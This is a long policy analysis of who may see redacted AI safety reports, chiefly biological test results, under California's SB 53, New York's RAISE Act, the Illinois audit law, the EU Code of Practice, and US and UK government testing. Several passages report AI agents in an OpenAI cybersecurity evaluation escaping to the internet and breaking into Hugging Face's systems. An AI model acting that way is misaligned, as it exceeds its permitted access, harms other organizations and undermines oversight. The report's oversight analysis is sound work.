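Employees are the people most likely to report a problem, and SB 53 protects those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. This probably includes many of the people who run biological tests. A developer may not punish them for giving information to the Attorney General or a federal authority, or use a contract to prevent them from doing so. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A biologist who thought that a redaction hid a failed safeguard could therefore report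 it, but would have a weaker claim to protection if the only complaint was that the summary was too short.

California nearly adopted a simpler arrangement in SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, a developer would have had to keep an unredacted copy of the auditor's report for as long as the model was available, plus five years, and give the Attorney General access to it on request. The Attorney General would not have needed an investigation or a subpoena to request it, though the report might not have contained every biological result, because the audit was meant to check compliance with the bill's safety rules. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft also provided for a Frontier Model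 Division, a state body that could have employed people able to understand such a report.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. SB 53 also required audits at first, starting in 2030. To answer opponents, legislators dropped that requirement and a provision letting the Attorney General issue regulations.

### How the law worked in 2026

No lawsuit under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026. The best-known accusation, made in February by a watchdog group called the Midas Project, concerned hacking rather than biology. The group accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with a high cybersecurity risk (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and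 that this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The Midas Project could make its accusation because it could compare two public documents, OpenAI's framework and its system card. It could not have checked a biological result that OpenAI had left out of a summary. The dispute also shows that a developer benefits from writing its framework vaguely, because vague wording makes the duty to comply with it unclear.

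The law faced a more serious test in the summer, when AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, an official at OES, told a state hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation into the hack.

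More than seven months after the law took effect, Bauer-Kahan, the chair of the responsible committee, could not say whether companies were complying. That is telling, though it is not evidence that they were breaking the law. The first official figures will not settle the matter either. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists OES's first annual report as due on 1 January 2027, and the law limits that report to anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. It need not include how many passages developers redacted, or why.

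In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues on how to put SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The report treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices that will shape the system for years. It also urges California to improve its ability to evaluate models and to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

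The verification half of this design is mostly missing for biological tests. A public body can compare a transparency report with a framework, but so can any member of the public. To verify a conclusion based on redacted transcripts, the public body would need the transcripts themselves, and SB 53 gives no agency a regular way to get them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that SB 53 should not be the final step, and note that it has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

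### Changes sought since August 2026

OpenAI had once opposed SB 53, but soon after the Hugging Face incident it asked for a stronger law. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. That would cover a repeat of the summer's hack, but it would not help readers find out what a company removed from a biology chapter.

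Two laws that Newsom signed in September could do more. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent organizations to assess AI models for safety, and The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) gives January 2028 as the deadline for the state to certify them. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law requires developers to show anyone the unredacted text, but together they could provide a group of vetted readers ready in advance, which the government lacked in the bird flu case.

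The state's recommendations of November 2026 would make outside checks compulsory. The Governor of California announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that they call for baseline standards set by the state rather than by companies, and for independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. They would also widen incident reporting. Independent testers could produce their own biological results, which would matter more than access to the text a company redacted, because a tester who has run the trial does not have to rely on the developer's summary of it. Independent testing would not by itself determine how much of those results the public sees.

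In early December, Attorney General Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes as an attempt to slow AI development and better manage its risks. The bill mainly targets AI that improves itself, but it would also require independent verification of monthly safety reports from the five fastest-moving companies, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). If those reports covered biological tests, and if the verifiers could read the underlying evidence, people outside the companies would regularly see information that SB 53 now lets companies withhold.

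## Who may read the full text in New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois copied SB 53's redaction clause almost word for word, and neither state has a right to read the passages that a developer removes. From 2028, Illinois will give that right to a private auditor. In the European Union, developers that have signed a voluntary code have promised to show a regulator the full report on each of their most advanced models, and the regulator must keep it confidential. The public may get either a short summary of that report or nothing.

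### The access right New York passed in 2025

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) required large developers to write a "safety and security protocol", much like SB 53's frontier AI framework. Among other things, the protocol had to describe in detail how the company tests whether a model could contribute to mass harm, including through a biological weapon.

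The developer had to publish the protocol but could make "appropriate redactions". The act defined these as removals necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets, or the privacy of employees and customers, or to withhold information that state or federal law controls. The developer could redact text to protect public safety only "to the extent the developer can reasonably predict such risks".

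Those grounds applied to the public copy. The attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services could ask for a fuller copy without first opening an investigation, and the developer could remove from it only what federal law required it to withhold. A developer could therefore leave a sensitive test procedure out of the public copy but would have to show it to either office on request.

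The right covered only the protocol, which describes how a company tests its models and need not contain the results. The developer had to keep a separate record of its tests and results, detailed enough for someone else to repeat the procedure, but the act gave no one a right to read that record. In the invented uplift trial from the discussion of SB 53, most of the model's benefit came from spotting one mistake in the laboratory procedure. New York officials could have asked to see how the company ran such trials, but they would have needed other powers to learn about the mistake. The act did require the company to keep a record of the trial, which SB 53 does not guarantee.

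The 2025 text also barred developers from knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about these documents. The word "omissions" covered undisclosed gaps directly, whereas in California the Attorney General would have to argue that an incomplete statement was misleading. But the act did not require developers to explain their redactions.

### What the final New York law kept

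Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

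The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the 2025 provisions, including the access right, and replaces them with a close copy of SB 53. Its redaction clause matches California's, including the duties to explain each redaction and keep the removed text. No clause entitles the attorney general or any other official to see that text on request.

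The legislature also dropped the duty to keep repeatable test records and the word "omissions", and it cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Readers gained the right to an explanation of each redaction, which the 2025 text did not include. The framework must also describe the developer's methods "in detail", a phrase missing from the matching clause of SB 53. This requirement applies to the developer's standing rules, but the developer still has to provide only a summary of the results of a particular biological test.

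A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the system. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, it will "receive the safety and security reports from developers instead of the AG". A reader could take this to mean that the access right moved from one agency to another, but the statute does not support that reading. It requires developers to send the office three things:

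- **Reports of critical safety incidents**, defined as in California, within 72 hours.
- **Summaries of risk from internal use**, every three months or on another schedule. The office must agree to any other schedule, while a California developer can set its own if it is reasonable.
- **A disclosure statement** that names the company's owners and contacts. No large developer may operate a frontier model in New York without one.

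The statement must also contain "all the information required by the office". Everything the act lists for the statement concerns ownership, addresses and contacts, so it would be hard for the office to defend using that phrase to request test results such as virology transcripts.

The office's power to make rules is more promising. The office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The act gives sending frameworks to the office as one example, but the list is open-ended, so a rule could arguably cover biological test results too. The act does not specify whether the office could require unredacted copies. A developer would argue that the legislature had just removed that right. The office could reply that the redaction clause applies only when a developer "publishes documents", and that a private filing is not a publication.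 A court could go either way, because the act's wording supports the office but its history supports the developer.

Confidentiality would also be a problem. The act exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from New York's public records law, but it does not mention frameworks or test results that developers submit under a later rule. Keeping those confidential would depend on the records law's general exemptions. The office should at least be able to afford specialists, because large developers must cover its operating costs.

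Without such a rule, the full text is most likely to come out in a lawsuit by the attorney general. As in California, someone would first have to suspect a problem. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the New York law has no whistleblower protections, so employees who know what was redacted have less reason to come forward there.

### The Illinois audit

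Illinois adopted a third arrangement in July 2026. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk SLG. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mostly follows SB 53, including the redaction clause, but adds a yearly audit by an outside party. No other state had required this of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act takes effect in January 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

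The audit works as follows:

1. The developer chooses and pays an auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings.
2. The auditor reads whatever is reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. The developer may insist that the auditor read this material on its premises and take no notes or copies.
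3. The auditor writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied. It must describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and explain what information the auditor reviewed.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

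The auditor checks compliance with the section of the act that contains the redaction clause and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A thorough auditor would therefore have to check whether each redaction was necessary and whether the developer explained it properly, which no one in California does routinely.

The auditor can also see more than the published documents. In the invented uplift trial, the auditor could ask for the scores and transcripts behind the company's two-sentence summary. If the experts had found a serious danger that the summary concealed, the auditor could report the summary as misleading. An accurate but uninformative summary would probably pass, as in California.

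An auditor may be poorly equipped to judge the biology. The act requires experience in employing or contracting with technical experts in the safety of frontier models, who may know little about growing viruses. A ban on notes would also make it hard to recalculate a margin of error or consult a virologist afterwards. The developer has good reason to control copies of dangerous material, but it could use the same restrictions to make an audit superficial.

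### What Illinois officials can see

Illinois officials have no right to the unredacted audit report. The act requires the developer to give the attorney general and the emergency agency access on request "with redactions", subject to the grounds in the redaction clause. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) also finds no provision that gives a state body an explicit right to unredacted copies. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the state's copy as redacted.

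The confusion probably comes from another part of the act, which exempts from public records requests any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the two bodies. That wording could suggest that they normally receive one, but the exemption only protects a report the state already has and doesn't require anyone to hand one over. The state might get an unredacted report through a lawsuit or from a developer who volunteers it.

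The exemption would still let a developer show Illinois officials the full audit report without worrying that a journalist would obtain it through a records request. It also covers the auditor's notes and working papers but does not mention unredacted system cards, so a developer sharing those would face the same uncertainty as in California.

Employees may report a violation or a serious danger to either body, and the act protects them from retaliation. But the clause meant to keep their reports out of public records mistakenly exempts reports made under Section 30 instead of Section 20, which contains the whistleblower rules. A court might well correct the error, but a biologist deciding whether to describe a redacted experiment to the attorney general would want to know about it.

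The developer redacts the auditor's report on it. It would struggle to justify removing a finding that it had broken the law, since that finding alone would help no attacker. It could more easily justify removing the technical reasons for the finding. Readers would then know that the auditor had found a fault in a biological assessment but not how serious it was. Under California's vetoed SB 1047, the Attorney General could have read the full report.

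### The EU's full Model Report

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the market. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three state laws. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives these companies one way to show that they comply. The independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties, according to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

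Companies choose whether to sign the code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. A company that has not signed must still obey the AI Act, but it has not made the code's promises about unredacted reports.

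The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to write a Model Report for each model the chapter covers. The report must justify the company's conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable and include any available reports from independent evaluators. If no independent evaluator took part, the company must explain why. The risks every signatory must assess include biological weapons.

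Signatories must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, access to the Model Report by the time they release the model. They may take up to 15 more business days if the office believes they are acting in good faith and they provide an interim report. They must normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The office also gets unredacted access to each company's framework.

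Companies must submit the Model Report without redactions unless "national security laws" require them. A US company that had run a classified biological test with the US government could therefore withhold the results from the EU. Export controls might also be an obstacle, as they were in the bird flu case, if a confidential report contained technical information about listed pathogens. It is unclear whether the code's exception would cover redactions made to comply with those controls.

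Even an unredacted report can contain little detail. The code allows a company to provide access through a public link, so a published system card could in principle serve as the Model Report if it had all the required contents. The AI Office would then see only what the public sees. It can also request a detailed description of the company's evaluations and results, which signatories must keep for at least ten years after release. California's OES has no comparable right. In the invented trial, the AI Office could look in that description for the number of participants, the scores and the step that made the difference.

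### When the EU public gets a summary

The code requires much less disclosure to the public. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A Model Report summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. Signatories need not publish one for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer", which roughly means no riskier than an earlier model they compare it with.

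In SB 53 the word "necessary" limits what a developer may remove, while in the EU code it limits what the developer has to publish. A signatory could argue that a public version would add little because the AI Office already has the full report. The counterargument is that outside researchers often find mistakes that a small regulator misses, so they need enough information to assess the risk themselves.

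The code allows removals "to protect sensitive commercial information" or "to not undermine the effectiveness of safety and/or security mitigations". The second ground clearly covers a method for bypassing a biological classifier. It applies less clearly to a test question that reveals how to grow a pathogen, since publishing the question would help an attacker without weakening any safeguard. This hardly matters in practice, because a high-level summary would not include the question anyway.

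Signatories do not have to mark or explain these removals, so a European reader may be unable to tell a redacted summary from a merely brief one. The same companies usually release their models in both places, so Europeans can also read the California documents, which should note where text is missing. American researchers and state officials, however, have no right to see the full Model Report, which the AI Office must treat as confidential under the AI Act.

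### What has happened since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models, restrict market access, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, 3 percent would be €300 million, while the highest fine for a single violation in New York or Illinois is $3 million.

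The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. She did not name the companies. Companies must answer formal requests and risk a fine if they ignore repeated ones.

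OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarizes. Euronews linked the requests to incidents in which the companies' AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems. The AI Office had judged the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers those incidents, and the account does not cover biological tests. But it suggests that the office will use its legal powers when a company's own disclosures are insufficient.

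Much less is known about the Model Reports. The Commission does not appear to publish a list of those it has received, so outsiders cannot tell which companies have kept their promise or how much biological detail they provided. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI published an account of how its practices match the code. This is the company's own description of its compliance, and outsiders cannot tell from it what the AI Office has read.

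It is also unclear how closely the office can examine what it receives. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit. A few dozen people have to cover biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and other dangers for every company subject to the rules. Even with the full text of a biological assessment, they may lack the time or expertise to find a mistake in it.

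### The legal regimes compared

In this table, "full text" means a published document with its redacted passages restored. The developer may also hold test records that never appeared in the document.

| Regime | What the public gets | Who has the full text | Who can compel access | Must the developer explain redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework and transparency report | The developer | The Attorney General, through an investigation or lawsuit | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows |
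| New York, 2025 text (since replaced) | Safety and security protocol | The developer | The attorney general and the homeland security division, on request | No |
| New York, final law (from January 2027) | Framework and transparency report | The developer | The attorney general, through a lawsuit; possibly the new office, if it makes a rule | Yes, as in California |
| Illinois (audits from 2028) | Framework, transparency report and redacted audit report | The developer; the auditor may read it | The auditor, by right; the attorney general, through a lawsuit | Yes, including those in the audit report |
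| EU code (signatories only) | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where necessary | The developer and the AI Office | The AI Office, which gets access without asking and can demand more | No |

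## What the US and British governments test, and what they publish

CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain test frontier models for biological and other risks before developers release them. Officials in California, New York and Illinois have no right to read what a developer removed from its safety report, but CAISI and UK AISI can run their own tests on models that developers voluntarily give them access to. In late 2024 the two bodies published joint reports on two named models. CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, and UK AISI has mostly published its biological results as totals and trends that do not identify a model.

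### What developers give CAISI and what they get back

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Those agreements continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

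Developers mainly provide the model itself, often with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. With the classifiers off, testers can see what help with dangerous pathogens a person would get after stealing or jailbreaking the model. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where evaluators could use questions based on secret knowledge of weapons.

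In return, the developer gets information about its model. The announcement mentions "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that a company does not have to fix a weakness CAISI finds. Evaluators from other agencies may join the tests and give feedback through a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). According to NIST, it had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

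The agreements almost certainly cover biology, although the announcement refers only to "national security-related capabilities and risks" without naming biology or chemistry. The Commerce Secretary's June 2025 statement on CAISI's role listed biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks it should focus on. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the new agreements are meant to reflect, also calls for testing with agencies that have expertise in biological and chemical weapons.

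By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Outsiders cannot tell from that number how many evaluations covered biology, which models were tested or what the testers found. They also cannot tell from the announcement whether the agreements limit what CAISI may publish, because it doesn't include the agreements' text.

The announcement also does not mention developers handing over the passages they remove from their own safety reports, as signatories of the EU code must do. CAISI may therefore know things about a model that the public does not, without having read the developer's full account of it. A mention of CAISI testing in a system card does not prove that the government holds a confidential annex.

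### What CAISI published from 2024 to 2026

The two joint reports from 2024 are the most detailed public account of this work on American models. The November report covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the December report covered OpenAI's o1. Each appeared within about a month of the model's release and compared the model with others on the market. Their biological chapters used LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research.

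Most of the LAB-Bench questions were already public, so an attacker could learn very little from the scores. But the questions tested general research skills rather than the particular steps that hold back someone making a weapon. Both reports included a warning not to treat the findings as a verdict on whether a model was safe. Still, they gave outsiders a government result for a named model to compare with the developer's own.

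Some of CAISI's later public work concerned Chinese models. A letter from Republican senator Ted Budd cites evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026 (Senator Budd's office, 2026). CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model fell short in areas such as accuracy, security and cost, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. These evaluations helped American companies decide whether to use a Chinese product, but did little to help readers check Anthropic's or OpenAI's biological claims.

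Even basic information about the programme became harder to find in May 2026, when the Commerce Department took its announcement of the three new agreements off its website within six days of publishing it. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the old link led first to an error page and later to CAISI's site.

The larger change came in June. On 9 June, Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction.

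The Journal linked the pause to growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to continue its testing and its work with other agencies. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the newspaper that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but her reply neither confirmed nor denied the pause.

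The pause has outlasted the order's main deadlines, which fell at the start of August. In November the Associated Press reported that the testing body had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

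### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

President Donald Trump signed the order behind the pause on 2 June 2026. Its text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create two things:

- **A classified benchmarking process.** It measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
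- **A voluntary framework.** Developers can ask whether a model is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". They also work with the government to choose those partners. Access is subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms.

The order does not authorize a mandatory licence for new models, and it doesn't mention biology. Read literally, it would not cover a model that could guide someone through growing a virus but was poor at hacking. This may matter little in practice, because the most capable models tend to be good at both. The omission matters more for secrecy, because the order classifies only the cyber benchmarks, while the reported pause applied to CAISI's model reviews in general and so would cover biological results too.

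On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework had been "complete by the deadline", but the White House would not disclose its contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The White House planned to give details only to participating companies, and the order did not require publication (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

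Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework's text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) says the group wants the text, the terms of participation, the participants' names, and the criteria for access to frontier models, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

The first records arrived within two weeks of the lawsuit, but nearly all of the 132 pages were redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they revealed little beyond the involvement of two senior technology officials. The government then reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September but declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

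That refusal came on 30 October. The government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, and said it could not reasonably separate out any part for release. It did provide an index, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One entry is a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

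The government withheld that document under three exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects from disclosure, and Exemption 5 covers privileged material such as internal deliberations. In August, a White House official speaking to reporters reportedly accepted that the framework was unclassified, but added that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That seems to conflict with the use of Exemption 1, although the document may contain some classified passages, or officials may have classified it later. Exemption 5 also seems ill-suited to finished rules that the government has discussed with outside companies.

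The index still lets readers know that a particular document exists and on what legal grounds they cannot see it, as with the redactions that SB 53 requires developers to explain. CAISI, by contrast, did not list its 40 or more evaluations in its May announcement, so readers cannot tell whether a biological report on a given model is being withheld or was never written.

### UK AISI's aggregate biological results

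UK AISI also relies on voluntary access, but it has continued to publish some biological findings. In May 2024 it released results for five models, which it identified only by colours such as red and purple. It had tested them on more than 600 private, expert-written questions about chemistry and biology. Some of the models answered about as well as people with PhD-level training.

Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 draws on about two years of tests. The report combines results across models to show how abilities have changed, and its main biological findings do not name the models.

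| Published result | What it shows | What the figure alone leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The best models beat experts by up to 60 percent on open-ended biology and chemistry questions | Models have passed specialists on written tests | Which model did best, and how far behind the others were |
| Models were up to 90 percent better than experts at troubleshooting laboratory work | The help extends to practical problems | Whether a released model would give this help with its safeguards on |
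| Novices with a model were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recovering a virus as those with only the internet | Models provide substantial uplift in planning | How many novices succeeded without a model |
| Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took about 10 minutes on one model, and over seven hours on another released six months later | Some safeguards have improved a great deal | Which company had the weak safeguards |

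The third result is an aggregate that leaves out the underlying success rates. A fivefold increase could mean a rise from 2 to 10 percent, with nine in ten novices still failing with the model's help, or a rise from 18 to 90 percent, with only one in ten failing. A government would need to know which was closer to the truth to decide how worried to be.

These figures are still useful for checking broad claims. If every developer reported that its models gave novices no real help with virology, the British results would be good evidence that some of those reports were wrong. The figures are much less useful for checking a company's claim in a system card that its model falls below a biological threshold. Readers can't identify that model's results in the British totals, and the developer could always reply that a worrying result came from a competitor's model.

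Leaving out model names has some safety benefit while a weakness such as the ten-minute jailbreak remains unfixed. Naming a model in a capability test carries less risk because its strength in biology is often obvious to its users.

In September 2026 the US government asked to test models first. The executive order already gives it up to 30 days of access before a developer releases a covered model to other trusted partners. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be one of those partners, and Britain did not respond to Axios's questions. If British testers have to wait, they could have less time to find problems before public release. The public would then depend more on the US testers, who no longer publish their findings.

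### The case for secrecy and the case against it

US officials have given little public justification for secrecy. The Journal's sources described a fear that advanced models could be misused for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but that is a reason to withhold dangerous details, not every result. The official who discussed the framework in August gave only one reason, that the government has no duty to broadcast unclassified material.

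UK AISI has given a clearer reason for keeping its methods confidential, which is that developers could manipulate the tests if they knew them. A company that had the questions could train its model to avoid the answers that worry testers, and the score would no longer measure the danger. This applies even to questions that would not help an attacker. It justifies keeping the questions private, but not the scores or sample sizes, because a developer cannot train against those.

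Another reason is that the agreements are voluntary. Developers hand over models with the safeguards removed, and the order promises them confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property. A company that expected the government to publish embarrassing findings might stop cooperating. But Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted publication in 2024 and were still working with CAISI in 2026.

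Budd supports the administration's security aims but asked it to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because open findings help researchers and companies build better tests. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote on X that the country could not regulate such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules", Forlini reported.

Protect Democracy makes the fullest case, arguing in its complaint that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that companies left out of early access cannot find out why. Favouritism would also be hard to detect. The group points to a government directive of 12 June that led to the worldwide suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. At first, only "trusted partners" regained access to Mythos 5, and the government has not published their names. The public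 has a strong interest in knowing what rules officials follow when they can act that quickly against a product.

Another part of the complaint is that outside evaluators cannot tell whether the government tests for the failures they are trying to fix. The complaint's point of comparison is the Hugging Face hack, after which OpenAI and two invited outside groups published detailed accounts within about six weeks. This comparison supports publishing the framework more strongly than publishing biological results. An account of how AI agents broke into a computer system can help defenders fix the vulnerability, while a full transcript of a virology test could help an attacker for years.

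The two sides disagree less about biology than their language suggests. None of these critics asks for test questions or model answers on pathogens, and Protect Democracy explicitly excludes classified material from its request. The dispute is mainly over rules, participants and general findings. The joint reports of 2024 are good evidence that a government can publish scores without the questions that would help an attacker, although this was easier in their case because the benchmark was mostly public.

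*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Mingyan Liu, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a way to check the classified work without publishing it. Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. She proposes bringing in research centres that the government funds but does not run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, because they already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. The extra step would take time, and the government has at most 30 days with a model.

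Liu designed the proposal for the order's cyber benchmarks, and the centres she names were chosen for their work on AI and computer security. A similar check on biological tests would need reviewers who know how to grow a virus.

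## What Anthropic redacts from its safety reports

CAISI publishes nothing and UK AISI mostly leaves out model names, so the public relies largely on developers for biological results on a named model. Anthropic's reports are long and openly redacted. The company removes some text because it could help an attacker and some because it is commercially sensitive. No outsider is entitled to the full text of a Risk Report. In 2025 Anthropic withheld its detailed account of how an attacker might use a model to build a weapon. Where the subject of a 2026 redaction is public, it is misalignment (AI behaviour that goes against what its developers intend), not biology. The company's most serious biological disclosure was that safeguards had been off for eleven months. This was missing from its February 2026 report because the company had not considered the platforms involved, not because it was redacted.

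### The May 2025 safeguards report

In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its protections were strong enough for models that might help people with basic scientific training obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to a notice near the front, the public report is a redacted version of an internal one that has more "proprietary company information", more "information that could enable threat actors", and "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement".

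The remaining reason, besides commercial secrecy and public safety, is that an analysis is unfinished. Unfinished figures can mislead, so a company has some reason to withhold them. But early results would also give the company its first evidence that a safeguard works less well than it hoped, and it could call almost any unwelcome finding preliminary. Anthropic did publish at least one unfinished analysis, an appendix of preliminary results from an uplift trial with a newly discovered jailbreak.

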